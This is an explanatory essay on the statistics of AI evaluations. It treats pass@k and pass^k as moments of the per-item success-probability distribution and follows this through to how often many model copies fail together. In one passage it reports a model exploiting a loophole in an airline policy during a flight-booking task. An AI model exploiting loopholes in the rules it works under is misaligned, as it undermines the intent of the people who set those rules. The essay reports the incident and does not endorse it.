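# Pass@k and pass^k as moments of the per-item success-probability distribution

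## Items, trials and the distribution of success probabilities

An evaluation of an AI model gives the model a set of tasks and scores the results. Language models choose their output partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Many evaluators now run every task several times and publish summary rates. The most common is average success. Two others are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. All three depend on how the model's chance of success is distributed across tasks.

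If a model's chance of success on a task is close to zero, running a hundred copies of it helps very little, because all hundred will probably fail.

### Items, trials and p

An *item* is one task, question or prompt in an evaluation, and a *trial* is one attempt by the model at an item. Papers also call items "problems" or "instances", and trials "samples", "runs" or "rollouts". A scorer marks each trial as a success or a failure. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the items are real issues from popular Python projects. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains, a trial there succeeds only if the model's code change fixes the failing tests without breaking the existing ones.

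The *per-item success probability*, p, is the chance that one trial on a given item succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define it as the average score over every course of action the agent might follow on the item, weighted by the probability of each, where a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0. For a given item and agent, p is the same on every trial, though its exact value is unknown.

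The *success-probability distribution*, F, records how p varies over the items. F(x) is the share of items on which p is at most x. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an evaluator draws at random from a population of two tasks. The evaluator picks the harder task with probability 0.75, and the agent succeeds on it with probability 0.2. The evaluator picks the easier task with probability 0.25, and the agent succeeds on it with probability 0.8. F is then 0 below 0.2, 0.75 from 0.2 up to 0.8, and 1 from there on. Average success is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, which matches neither task's success probability. Swapping the two weights raises the average to 0.65, although the agent has not changed.

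The items may be the benchmark's own, each with equal weight, or a wider population that the benchmark stands in for. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards institute, calls average success on the benchmark's own items "benchmark accuracy" and average success on the wider population "generalized accuracy", and warns that the two may differ meaningfully. F may also differ between the two sets of items.

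### What p depends on

The success probability p is a property of the whole pipeline (model, prompt, tools, time limit, computing resources and scorer), not of the model or the item alone. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) calls p "operational" for this reason. Changing the cap on output length, or the program that extracts the answer, makes p a different quantity.

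The effects can be large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified. They varied the scaffold, the program that passes the model's commands to its tools and returns the results. The model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of items on average with a minimal scaffold and 34.9% with a more elaborate one. They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each next token (a word or piece of a word). With the minimal scaffold, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 cut the success rate of another model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4%. For Devstral-2, lowering it from 0.2 to 0 made no significant difference.

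Even memory limits can change an item's p. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, that kept the model, scaffold and items the same. Removing strictly enforced memory and processor limits raised the score by 6 percentage points. One item requires fitting a Bayesian network, and some models begin by installing a large set of statistics packages. This works under generous limits, but under tight ones the machine runs out of memory before the model starts writing its solution. For a model with that habit, p on this item is near zero under tight limits and may be reasonably high under generous ones, a much larger change than the 6-point shift in the average.

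An item's success probability p also depends on how trials are scored. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduced a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 trials each, counts system errors as failures, so an unreliable connection to the model lowers p. Anthropic describes a flight-booking item on which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached a better result for the customer, but the scorer marked it as a failure. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, and fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points. The ranking of the 19 agents barely changed, but defects matter more when studying the hardest items, because a defective item can look exactly like a hard one.

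The maintainers of Terminal-Bench apply this point in their rule for version numbers. Evaluators must rerun the trials after a new prompt, tool or resource limit is introduced, and regrade the old trials when there is a new scorer. The old results remain usable as they are only after changes such as documentation updates.

### Three kinds of variation

Suppose now that the pipeline stays put. The success counts from an evaluation still mix three things that are easy to confuse.

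One source of variation is randomness between trials on the same item, which persists even at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Qwen3-32B ten times at that setting, and its overall success rate ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. They attribute this to rounding in parallel arithmetic and the way servers batch requests. Two runs on the same item often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small early difference grows into a different strategy.

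Differences in p between items are another matter, and they would remain even if an oracle announced every p exactly. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the randomness between trials "prediction noise" and the contribution of differences between items "data noise", and separates them with the law of total variance. Write E for an average over items, Var for a variance over items, and m for average success, E[p]. For a single trial on a random item,

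m(1 − m) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)].

The left side is the total variance of the score. Var(p) comes from differences between items, and E[p(1 − p)] from randomness within them. In the two-task example, the total is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, of which 0.0675 comes from the difference between the tasks and 0.16 from randomness on a given task. The average success rate determines the total but not how it divides between these two sources. NIST found an example in BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark, where a set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two groups of questions. The models were more consistent on any one question, but varied more from question to question, when the questions were about small tables of data than when they were about formal fallacies.

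The remaining source of variation is the evaluator's uncertainty about an item's p, which is not a property of the agent. *Bank-World* (2026) tests agents on 25 banking tasks with eight attempts at each. In one setting, OpenAI's Sol failed all eight attempts on 5 tasks, passed all eight on 8 tasks, and had mixed results on the other 12. On the 5 tasks it always failed, p may still be above 0. An item with p = 0.1 produces eight straight failures with probability 0.9^8, about 43%, and an item with p = 0.01 does so about 92% of the time. More trials reduce this uncertainty but do not change the spread of F.

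Milletarì and Kundu stress that F describes differences across tasks, each of which has one definite p. F does not express uncertainty, although uncertainty can also take the form of a distribution between 0 and 1. They also point out that a histogram of *observed* pass rates is not F. Items with identical p will show different pass rates after a few trials, so the histogram is typically wider than F. With eight trials per item in the two-task example, the observed rates would have a variance of 0.0675 + 0.16/8 = 0.0875, about 30% more than the variance of F.

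### Conditional independence

Nearly everything computed from p and F assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that trials on one item are independent of each other given that item's p. Once p is known, the failure of the first trial gives no information about the second. This assumption suits language models better than people because, as Wang remarks, a model can start afresh each time, whereas a person cannot completely forget an earlier attempt at a question. The assumption can still fail for models, for instance when several runs share a faulty server.

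Trials that are independent given p are dependent when p is unknown, because a failure is evidence that the item is hard, which makes another failure more likely. In the two-task example, one trial on a random task fails with probability 0.65, so two independent trials would both fail with probability 0.65² = 0.4225. Two trials on the same random task both fail with probability 0.75 × 0.8² + 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.49. The difference, 0.0675, equals the variance of p. Milletarì and Kundu derive the general result that the covariance between two trials on the same random item is Var(p).

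Evaluators observe only successes and failures, but a theorem of Bruno de Finetti justifies describing them with a hidden success probability p. A sequence of trials is *exchangeable* if its order does not matter, so that success-failure-failure is exactly as likely as failure-failure-success. *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* (2018) states that every infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones is a mixture of independent ones. This means that if the trials could go on forever and their order does not matter, they behave as if someone had first drawn a p and then tossed a coin with that bias for every trial. For trials on a randomly chosen item, F is the distribution from which p is drawn.

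De Finetti's theorem requires an exchangeable sequence that continues for ever. *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2023) repeats the standard counterexample for finite sequences, a pair of trials in which exactly one succeeds and each is equally likely to be the success, as when two runs compete for a single software licence. The pair is exchangeable, but no p drawn in advance could produce it, because two independent trials with the same p have the same outcome at least half the time. Singh and Singh also warn that exchangeability over a finite batch of trials is not enough for pass@k. If the batch is a short part of a much longer exchangeable sequence, however, it is approximately a mixture of independent trials.

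### Moments

A *moment* of F is the average of a power of p over the items. The first moment, E[p], is average success. The second, E[p²], is the average of the squares, and so on upwards. Take three items of equal weight, with p equal to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9:

| | p | p² | p³ | p^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard item | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0000000001 |
| Middling item | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
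| Easy item | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.349 |
| Average (the moment) | 0.5 | 0.357 | 0.285 | 0.117 |

If all three items had p = 0.5, the first moment would again be 0.5, but the second would be 0.25, the third 0.125 and the tenth about 0.001. The higher moments therefore depend on the spread of p, while the average does not. They also give increasing weight to the upper end of F. For the original three items, the easy item supplies over 99% of the tenth moment. Averaging powers of the failure probability, 1 − p, gives increasing weight to the lower end instead. The average of (1 − p)^10 over the original items is also 0.117, but nearly all of it comes from the hard item.

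Given p, two trials both succeed with probability p², so the rate at which pairs of trials both succeed estimates the second moment of p. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) lists such rates for eight runs of each model on auditing tasks. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have the same average success rate, 0.29, but two trials both succeed at a rate of 0.21 for GLM-5.2 and 0.17 for Kimi K3. For all eight trials succeeding, the rates are 0.16 and 0.00. GLM-5.2 evidently solves some tasks nearly every time, while Kimi K3's successes come from tasks that it solves only some of the time.

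These calculations derive the rates from F, but readers of a published evaluation know only a few rates and not F. Infinitely many trials on each item would determine F, since the mixture in de Finetti's theorem is unique, but the evaluations described here stop at eight, ten or twenty. How much can readers learn from published success rates about the items on which nearly every copy of a model fails?

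## How average success, pass@k and pass^k follow from one distribution

Each of the three published rates is the average over F of a function of p. Writing out these functions shows what each rate depends on and when one rate determines another.

### From one item to a whole benchmark

If k trials of a single item with success probability p are conditionally independent, their probabilities multiply. All k trials succeed with probability p^k, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one succeeds unless all fail, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

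For an item drawn at random from the benchmark, each of these probabilities has to be averaged over F:

average success = E[p]

pass^k = E[p^k]

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k] = 1 − R(k)

R(k), the *joint failure rate*, is the chance that all k trials on a random item fail. When k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal average success (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, 2026). The formula for pass^k is the definition of the k-th moment of F, so *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) also calls the r-th moment of p the "pass^r curve", and computes it separately for tasks of each length.

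The power is applied to each item's probability before averaging. Milletarì and Kundu warn that putting the benchmark's average success into the formula instead generally gives a different quantity. Two invented benchmarks show how large the difference can be. On benchmark A, p is 0.9 on every item. On benchmark B, p is 1 on 90% of the items and 0 on the remaining 10%.

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
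|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass^2 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| pass@2 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | 0.99999999 | 0.90 |
| R(8) | 0.00000001 | 0.10 |

Failures on A are due to chance, so a second attempt will usually succeed. On B, the model fails only on the impossible items, so retrying doesn't help. If eight copies of the model attempt a random item, all eight fail once in a hundred million times on A and one time in ten on B.

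### Converting one metric into the other

Since pass^k and pass@k come from the same F, there is an exact conversion between them. For k = 2, expanding the square gives (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p + p². Averaging over the items and subtracting from 1 leaves

pass@2 = 2 × average success − pass^2.

Benchmark A gives 1.80 − 0.81 = 0.99 and benchmark B gives 1.80 − 0.90 = 0.90, as in the table. The formula also follows from counting. Two trials produce 2 × E[p] successes on average, but this total double-counts the cases where both trials succeed, so the formula subtracts their probability once.

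The same expansion works for any k. Singh and Singh write R(k) as a sum of moments with alternating signs, and in terms of the published metrics their formula becomes

pass@k = C(k,1)·pass^1 − C(k,2)·pass^2 + C(k,3)·pass^3 − … ± pass^k,

where C(k,j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of k and the signs alternate to the end. For k = 3 this is 3·pass^1 − 3·pass^2 + pass^3, which gives 2.70 − 2.43 + 0.729 = 0.999 on benchmark A. To go the other way, write p as 1 − (1 − p) and expand again. The result is the identical formula with pass@ and pass^ exchanged, so that pass^2 = 2 × average success − pass@2.

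Converting between pass^k and pass@k requires the values for every number of attempts from 1 to k. Most publications give only average success and the value at one larger k, which is not enough to compute pass@20 from pass^20. Even a complete list may be useless if its values have been rounded. The coefficient of pass^10 in the formula for pass@20 is 184,756. Rounding pass^10 to the nearest tenth of a percentage point introduces an error of up to 0.0005, which can change the computed pass@20 by 92, although the true value lies between 0 and 1.

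Swapping which outcome counts as a success also turns each metric into 1 minus the other. Suppose the items are harmful requests and p is the chance that the model refuses. A safety team might count refusals as successes and report pass^k, the chance that the model refuses all k times. A red team might count harmful answers as successes and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts produces a harmful answer. Over eight attempts, a model with the refusal rates of benchmark A answers harmfully at least once on 57% of the requests, compared with 10% for a model with those of benchmark B, although both answer harmfully on 10% of single attempts. At a fixed average, heterogeneity between items lowers pass@k, which makes retries less likely to solve a task but also makes repeated attacks less likely to succeed.

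### What the curves can and cannot look like

Pass^k is at least m^k, where m is again average success. This follows from Jensen's inequality: the graph of p^k curves upwards, so the average of the powers is at least the power of the average. Pass^k is at most m, since p^k never exceeds p. The same reasoning applied to failures puts R(k) between (1 − m)^k and 1 − m.

Any benchmark with an average of 0.9 has a pass^8 between 0.43 and 0.90 and an R(8) between 0.00000001 and 0.10. Benchmark A is at the lower end of both ranges, and benchmark B is at the upper end. An average of 0.9 therefore leaves the joint failure rate of eight copies uncertain by a factor of ten million.

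There are further restrictions on how the pass^k curve falls as k grows. The drop from pass^k to pass^(k+1) is E[p^k(1 − p)], which is the chance that k trials succeed and the next one fails. Being a probability, it cannot be negative, so the curve never rises. The amount by which one drop exceeds the next is E[p^k(1 − p)²], the chance that k trials succeed and the next two fail. That cannot be negative either, so the drops never get bigger. Successive values of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.78 are impossible for this reason: the curve would drop by 0.05 and then by 0.07. The pattern continues through differences of differences without end, and mathematicians call a sequence that obeys all of these conditions *completely monotone*. (Estimates from a handful of trials can stray outside some of the limits, for instance by falling slightly below m^k.)

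The ratio of pass^(k+1) to pass^k is the chance that an item passes once more after passing k times in a row. It never falls as k grows, because longer runs of successes come increasingly from easy items. The ratio is 0.9 for every k on benchmark A, and 1 for every k ≥ 1 on benchmark B.

As k grows, pass^k approaches the share of items with p exactly 1, and R(k) approaches the share with p exactly 0. If pass@k and pass^k are equal for some k of 2 or more, every item must have p equal to 0 or 1, as on benchmark B, because any p in between makes at least one success more likely than k successes. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, GPT-6-astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3 on one group of tasks. The agent therefore passed each of those tasks in either all three attempts or none, but three attempts are too few to establish that p was 0 or 1.

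The complete pass^k curve determines all of F, by a theorem that Felix Hausdorff published in 1921. Any completely monotone sequence that starts at 1 (the value for k = 0) is the sequence of moments of exactly one distribution between 0 and 1. To see why two different distributions can't share all their moments, suppose we run n trials on every item and record the share of items with at most xn successes. As n grows, the observed success rates approach the true p, and this share approaches F(x), except possibly at a value of x where F jumps. For each n, the share is a combination of pass^1 to pass^n, by the same kind of expansion as before, so the pass^k curve determines F. The complete pass@k curve does too, because it can be converted into the pass^k curve.

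The theorem assumes exact values for every k. As Singh and Singh stress, an evaluation with n trials per item supplies only the first n moments. Working out how much those moments reveal about F is a harder problem, which a later section discusses.

### Counting items above a threshold

Counting the items that reach a chosen level of reliability describes F more directly. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) defines Cover@τ as the share of items on which p is at least τ. We write G(τ) for this share. On benchmark A, G is 1 for thresholds up to 0.9 and 0 above that. On benchmark B, it is 0.9 for every threshold above 0.

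Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of these shares. For one item,

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫₀^p k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ,

which says that the item earns a little credit for each threshold τ that it clears. Averaging over the items replaces "this item clears τ" with the share of items that clear it:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ.

This is integration by parts applied to the formula for pass@k. The weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) integrate to 1. When k = 1 they are constant, so average success is the area under G. As k grows, they concentrate at low thresholds, on a scale of about 1/k. For pass@100, 63% of the weight lies below τ = 0.01 and 95% lies below 0.03, so pass@100 is roughly the fraction of items on which the model has at least a 1% chance of success.

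For pass^k, the same argument gives weights of kτ^(k−1), which are concentrated near τ = 1. In pass^100, 63% of the weight lies above τ = 0.99. For large k, neither pass@k nor pass^k is sensitive to how p varies in the middle of its range.

Whether success at such low thresholds counts as ability is debatable. Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on probability problems from a mathematics benchmark called OMEGA. With 8,192 attempts per problem, it solved every one. But the test set has only 30 distinct answers, and a model that picked among them at random would have a pass@100 of 97%. Across five OMEGA tasks chosen to differ from the training problems, the model had a success rate of at least 0.2 on 15% of problems and at least 0.8 on only 1%. After reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, the best version reached those rates on 34% and 23%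 of problems. On the probability task, the original model still had a higher pass@k than the trained versions at large k. Its advantage came from very low thresholds, and its coverage dropped sharply by τ = 0.025.

The argument applies to questions with few possible answers, as Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge. A random guess has almost no chance of producing a working program or a valid proof, so on those tasks a small positive p is better evidence of some ability.

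Threshold shares also show when the ranking of two models can depend on the metric. If one model's G is at least as high as the other's at every τ, its average success, pass@k and pass^k are also at least as high for every k, because each is an average of G with positive weights. If the curves cross, the ranking can depend on the metric. For example, if we treat benchmarks A and B as two models tested on the same items, their curves cross at τ = 0.9, and A has the higher pass@k while B has the higher pass^k for every k above 1.

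*Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold on the observed trials instead of on p, defining G-Pass@k as the probability that at least a share τ of k trials succeed. Setting τ to 1 gives pass^k, and letting it fall towards 0 gives pass@k. With eight trials, benchmark A scores 0.96 when at least six must succeed, 0.81 when at least seven must and 0.43 when all eight must, while benchmark B scores 0.90 at all three thresholds. A therefore ranks above B if the evaluator allows two failures in eight, but below B if the evaluator allows only one. In the paper's experiments with competition mathematics, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 76.3% when at least half of 16 trials had to succeed and 48.3% when all 16 had to.

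### Where real agents fall between A and B

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced the name pass^k. In each trial, an agent talks to a customer played by another language model and changes records in a database. The trial succeeds if the database ends up in the right state and the customer has received the required information. The best agent tested, built on GPT-4o, succeeded in about 61% of trials on the 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8 was just under 25%.

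Yao and colleagues presented that drop as a sign of how inconsistent agents were, which is a fair reading for a shop that handles the same request thousands of times. Compared with the possible range, though, 25% is high. Pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or 2%, if all the tasks had been equally hard, and 61% if each had been either certain or impossible. GPT-4o evidently completed some retail tasks almost every time and had varying results on many others.

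More recent models differ widely in where they fall within this range. *One Success Isn't Reliability*, whose 507 business tasks with 20 trials each appeared in the previous section, lists how many tasks each model passed every time and how many it never passed. Two pairs of models with similar averages stand out:

| Model | Average success | Passed 20 of 20 | Passed 0 of 20 | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
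| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 tasks | 106 tasks | 160 tasks |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 tasks | 45 tasks | 334 tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 tasks | 147 tasks | 129 tasks |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 tasks | 31 tasks | 408 tasks |

If all tasks were equally hard, a model with Claude Opus 5's average of 66.5% would be expected to pass all 20 trials on 0.03% of tasks, or fewer than one of the 507. Claude Opus 5 did so on 241 tasks (47.5%). GPT-5.4 would be expected to do so on 0.02% of tasks and did so on 25.2%. Both models are far from benchmark A, and Claude Opus 5 is much closer to B than GPT-5.4 is.

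Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are a close real-life example of the A and B comparison. The difference between their average success rates is well within the margin of error, and on tasks with mixed results, both succeed in about 60% of trials. They differ mainly in the share of tasks they solved in every trial or in none, which is 68% for Claude Opus 5 and 34% for GPT-5.4. Someone who needs the same task done correctly every time would choose Claude Opus 5, but GPT-5.4 is better for someone who can run 20 copies and pick out a correct result, because it solved 91% of the tasks at least once, compared with 79% for Claude Opus 5.

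The second pair, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, differs even more. GPT-6 Astra comes fifth on average success and second on the number of tasks it always passes. Kimi-K3 has almost the same average but always passes less than a third as many tasks. It also has the highest pass@20 of all the models tested, 93.9%.

The benchmark's published pass^20 for GPT-5.4 is 30.6%, higher than its 25.2% share of perfect scores, because the formula gives partial credit to tasks with 19 or fewer successes. The published figure for Claude Opus 5 equals its share of perfect scores, so the raw counts are fairer to compare.

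### Which rate to report

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, thinks evaluators should rarely report pass@k. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker argues that the metric is "exponentially forgiving" because some fairly low k will make almost anything look good. If success means rolling a 20 on a twenty-sided die, pass@100 is 99.4%, even though 95% of rolls fail. People who get one good result in ten tries conclude the product is junk. They also give agents jobs with several steps and are satisfied only if every step works. Brooker considers pass^k a much better metric for such jobs.

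The die is an extreme case of benchmark A, with the same low p on every item. Brooker is right that pass@100 alone cannot distinguish it from an agent that solves 99.4% of items every time, but average success can. The objection is therefore strongest against publishing pass@k alone, or with k set to more attempts than any user would pay for.

Brooker also allows an exception for simple tasks with a reliable evaluator and no human in the loop. Yao and colleagues made much the same distinction when they introduced pass^k. Programmers can run unit tests on every attempt and keep one that passes, so for them pass@k measures the chance of finding a solution. Without some way to recognise the successful attempt, a high pass@k has little practical value. A customer-service agent gets one attempt at each conversation and has to be right every time. The dispute is then mostly about which of these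 situations is typical.

The argument about jobs with several steps needs a qualification, because the k trials in pass^k are all attempts at one item, whereas the steps of a job are usually different items. If a model tries eight items once each, drawn independently from a benchmark, the chance that it succeeds on all eight is m^8. This is 0.43 on both benchmarks A and B, even though B's pass^8 is 0.90. So a high pass^k is evidence that the model will repeat a task reliably, but it can badly overstate the chance of completing a chain of different tasks.

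Milletarì and Kundu conclude that average success, pass@k and pass^k measure different things and that evaluators should report all three. They compared the open model Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on business tasks. Average success rose in all five business areas, including from 48% to 62% in banking support. Pass^5 and pass^20 also rose, but the changes in pass@5 and pass@20 were too small to distinguish from noise. They interpret this to mean that training made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve and added few new ones. Average success alone would not have shown this. Training can even move the rates in opposite directions, so *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tracks changes in both average success and pass@256. It counts a method as unsuccessful if average success rises but pass@256 falls.

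Pass@k is the relevant metric for whether many copies of a model will fail together, because the joint failure rate R(k) is 1 − pass@k. Evaluators would help readers most by publishing the number of successes on each item. Readers could then estimate any of these rates for every k up to the number of trials, which they cannot do from an average and a single pass@k.

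## What the distribution says about many copies failing together

The average success rate determines how often many copies of a model will all fail only if each copy works on a different item. If the copies share an item, how often they all fail also depends on the rest of F, mostly on its lower end, which represents the items the model is least likely to solve.

### One shared item or many separate ones

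Suppose a programmer asks N copies of a model to fix the same randomly chosen bug. All N fail with probability R(N) = 1 − pass@N. Now suppose a help desk gives each of N copies a different customer's request, drawn independently. Each copy fails with probability 1 − m, where m is the average success probability, so all N fail with probability (1 − m)^N.

The expected number of failures is N(1 − m) in both cases, but copies that share an item tend to fail together. On the 507 business tasks of *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Claude Opus 5 failed all 20 trials on 106 tasks. Twenty copies facing one random task from this set would all fail about 21% of the time. If each copy had its own independently drawn task, all 20 would fail with probability 0.335^20, or about 3 in 10 billion. The average number of failures is 6.7 out of 20 in both cases.

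Giving each copy a different item doesn't guarantee that the items are independent draws from the whole benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 32% of trials overall, but in 69% on retail tasks and only 8% on car insurance tasks. If twenty copies each received a task drawn independently from the full set, all twenty would fail about 0.04% of the time. At an insurance company where every request concerns car insurance, all twenty would fail about 18% of the time, even though no two share a task.

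### Correlation between two copies

As the first section showed, two trials on the same random item have covariance Var(p), even though they are independent once the item is known. Var(p) equals pass^2 − m², and dividing it by the variance of a single score, m(1 − m), gives the correlation between two copies:

ρ = (pass^2 − m²) / (m(1 − m)).

Liu (2026) derives this formula in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* and shows that ρ always lies between 0 and 1. Two copies of one model given the same item therefore fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. Benchmark A from the previous section, where p is 0.9 on every item, has ρ = (0.81 − 0.81)/0.09 = 0. Benchmark B, where p is 0 on 10% of the items and 1 on the rest, has ρ = (0.90 − 0.81)/0.09 = 1.

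Once one copy has failed an item, a second copy fails it with probability 1 − m + ρm. In FinancialAuditBench, the set of auditing tasks, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both have an average success rate m of 0.29, but ρ is about 0.61 for GLM-5.2 and 0.42 for Kimi K3. Either model would fail a fresh item 71% of the time, but after one copy has failed, a second copy fails the same item about 89% of the time for GLM-5.2 and 83% for Kimi K3.

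For more than two copies, m and ρ are not enough. Consider two more invented benchmarks. On benchmark C, p is 0.5 on 20% of the items and 1 on the rest. On benchmark D, p is 0 on about 4.7% of the items and about 0.944 on the rest. Both have an average of 0.90, a pass^2 of 0.85 and a ρ of 0.44, but their joint failure rates soon separate:

| Copies on one item | R(N) on benchmark C | R(N) on benchmark D |
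|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.047 |
| 100 | below 10^−30 | 0.047 |

C's failures come from items that each copy solves about half the time, so a few more copies are enough to fix them. About half of D's failures come from items that no copy can solve. Liu works out the exact range of third moments that a given m and pass^2 allow, and C and D are at opposite ends of it. R(3) must therefore lie between 0.025 and 0.047 for any benchmark with their average and correlation. That range is fairly narrow, but D's R(10) is about 240 times C's.

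### How many of the copies fail

Total failure is one extreme of a wider distribution. For an item with success probability p, a particular set of j copies fails while the other N − j succeed with probability (1 − p)^j p^(N−j). Counting the possible sets and averaging over the items gives

P(exactly j of N copies fail) = C(N,j) · E[(1 − p)^j p^(N−j)].

Setting j = N gives R(N), and j = 0 gives pass^N.

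The distribution of the number of failures can be very different from a bell shape. With ten copies and an average success of 0.5, if p is 0.5 on every item, the number of failures is usually close to five, and all ten copies fail on about one item in a thousand. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every number of failures from 0 to 10 is equally likely, so all ten fail on one item in 11. The variance of the number of failures is N·m(1 − m)·(1 + (N − 1)ρ), because every pair of copies contributes its covariance. When p is evenly spread, ρ is 1/3, which doubles the standard deviation from 1.6 to 3.2.

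By the law of large numbers, the fraction of copies that fail on a given item approaches 1 − p as N grows. When N is large, the items on which at least 90% of the copies fail are therefore almost exactly those with p below 0.1. The probability that a random item is one of them is close to F(0.1), unless many items have p at or very near 0.1. With 1,000 copies, the outcome is in real doubt only for items with p between about 0.08 and 0.12.

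The probability that *all* N copies fail depends on a much smaller part of F. Like pass@N, it is sensitive only to items with p of order 1/N or less. With 1,000 copies, all of them fail 37% of the time on an item with p = 0.001, less than 1% of the time on an item with p = 0.005, and practically never on an item with p = 0.1.

Suppose that p is at least 0.5 on 80% of a benchmark's items. If p is 0 on the remaining 20%, 1,000 copies all fail on those items. If p is 0.05 there instead, the chance that all 1,000 fail on any one of them is practically zero. In both cases, at least 90% of the copies fail on each of those items.

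This greatly affects how much data an evaluator needs. Twenty trials per item are enough for a rough estimate of F(0.1), since they easily separate items with p = 0.5 from items with p = 0.02. But an item with p = 0.005 fails all 20 trials 90% of the time, so it usually looks the same as an impossible one. With these data, an evaluator can estimate roughly how often at least 90% of a thousand copies will fail, but must assume something about the hard-item tail to estimate how often all of them will.

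Which of these events matters depends on how the outputs are used. If a reliable test can pick out a correct answer, one success is enough, and R(N) is the relevant rate. If the copies vote on a yes-or-no question, the vote is wrong when most of them fail, and the probability of this approaches F(0.5) as N grows. The average and ρ may constrain F(0.5) very little. Liu shows that with an average of 0.5 and a ρ of 0.1, a vote among a very large number of copies could be right on anywhere from 5% to 95% of the items.

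### The next copy after k failures

Suppose k copies have attempted a random item and all of them have failed. The next copy also fails with probability

R(k+1) / R(k),

which is the chance that k + 1 copies all fail, divided by the chance that the first k do. Like the ratio for runs of successes in the previous section, it never falls as k grows, because longer runs of failures come increasingly from hard items.

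The ratio stays at 10% on benchmark A and at 100% on benchmark B. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, R(k) is 1/(k + 1). So after ten failures, the eleventh copy fails with probability 11/12, or about 92%.

Many measured pass@k curves imply that R(k) falls roughly as a power of k, for reasons covered in a later section. If R(k) is proportional to k^(−b), the ratio R(k + 1)/R(k) is (k/(k + 1))^b, which is about 1 − b/k for large k. With b = 0.3, if 100 copies have all failed, the next copy fails with probability 99.7%.

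Running another hundred copies at that point doesn't help much, because they would all fail with probability 2^(−0.3), or 81%. An even chance of at least one success would take about 900 extra copies instead of 100, if the power law continues that far.

### Better on average, but failing on the same tasks

Training can improve average success considerably without making joint failure much rarer. In Milletarì and Kundu's before-and-after comparison of Qwen3.8-27B, described earlier, average success and pass^k rose while pass@20 barely moved. *One Success Isn't Reliability*, which describes the training, reports that average success rose from 51.7% to 60.8% over the 507 tasks. The original model's pass@20 was 89.4%, so it failed all 20 trials on 54 tasks.

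In Milletarì and Kundu's task counts, the trained model also failed every trial on 35 of those 54 tasks and solved the other 19 at least once. Pass@20 hardly changed, so a similar number of tasks must have gone from a few successes to none. With only 20 trials per task, some of the change in both directions is probably luck.

The training is a large improvement for copies that work on separate tasks, cutting the chance that 20 of them all fail from about 5 in 10 million to about 7 in a billion. For 20 copies on one shared task, that chance stays near 11%. If one of those copies fails, the chance that the other 19 also fail rises from about 22% to about 27%, so joint failures make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

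The choice of training tasks may be part of the explanation. Before training, the trainers tested the model on possible tasks and left out those it probably solved less than 8% of the time. During training, they also replaced any group of attempts that all had the same outcome, because the method learns by comparing better and worse attempts at the same task. Both steps focus training on tasks the model can already solve sometimes. The result comes from one model and one training run, and does not rule out a modest improvement in pass@20.

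### The same argument in software reliability

Another way to reduce joint failure is to use copies that differ. Software engineers studied this idea in the 1980s under the name *N-version programming*. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system adopts the majority output. Advocates hoped that versions written in isolation would also fail independently.

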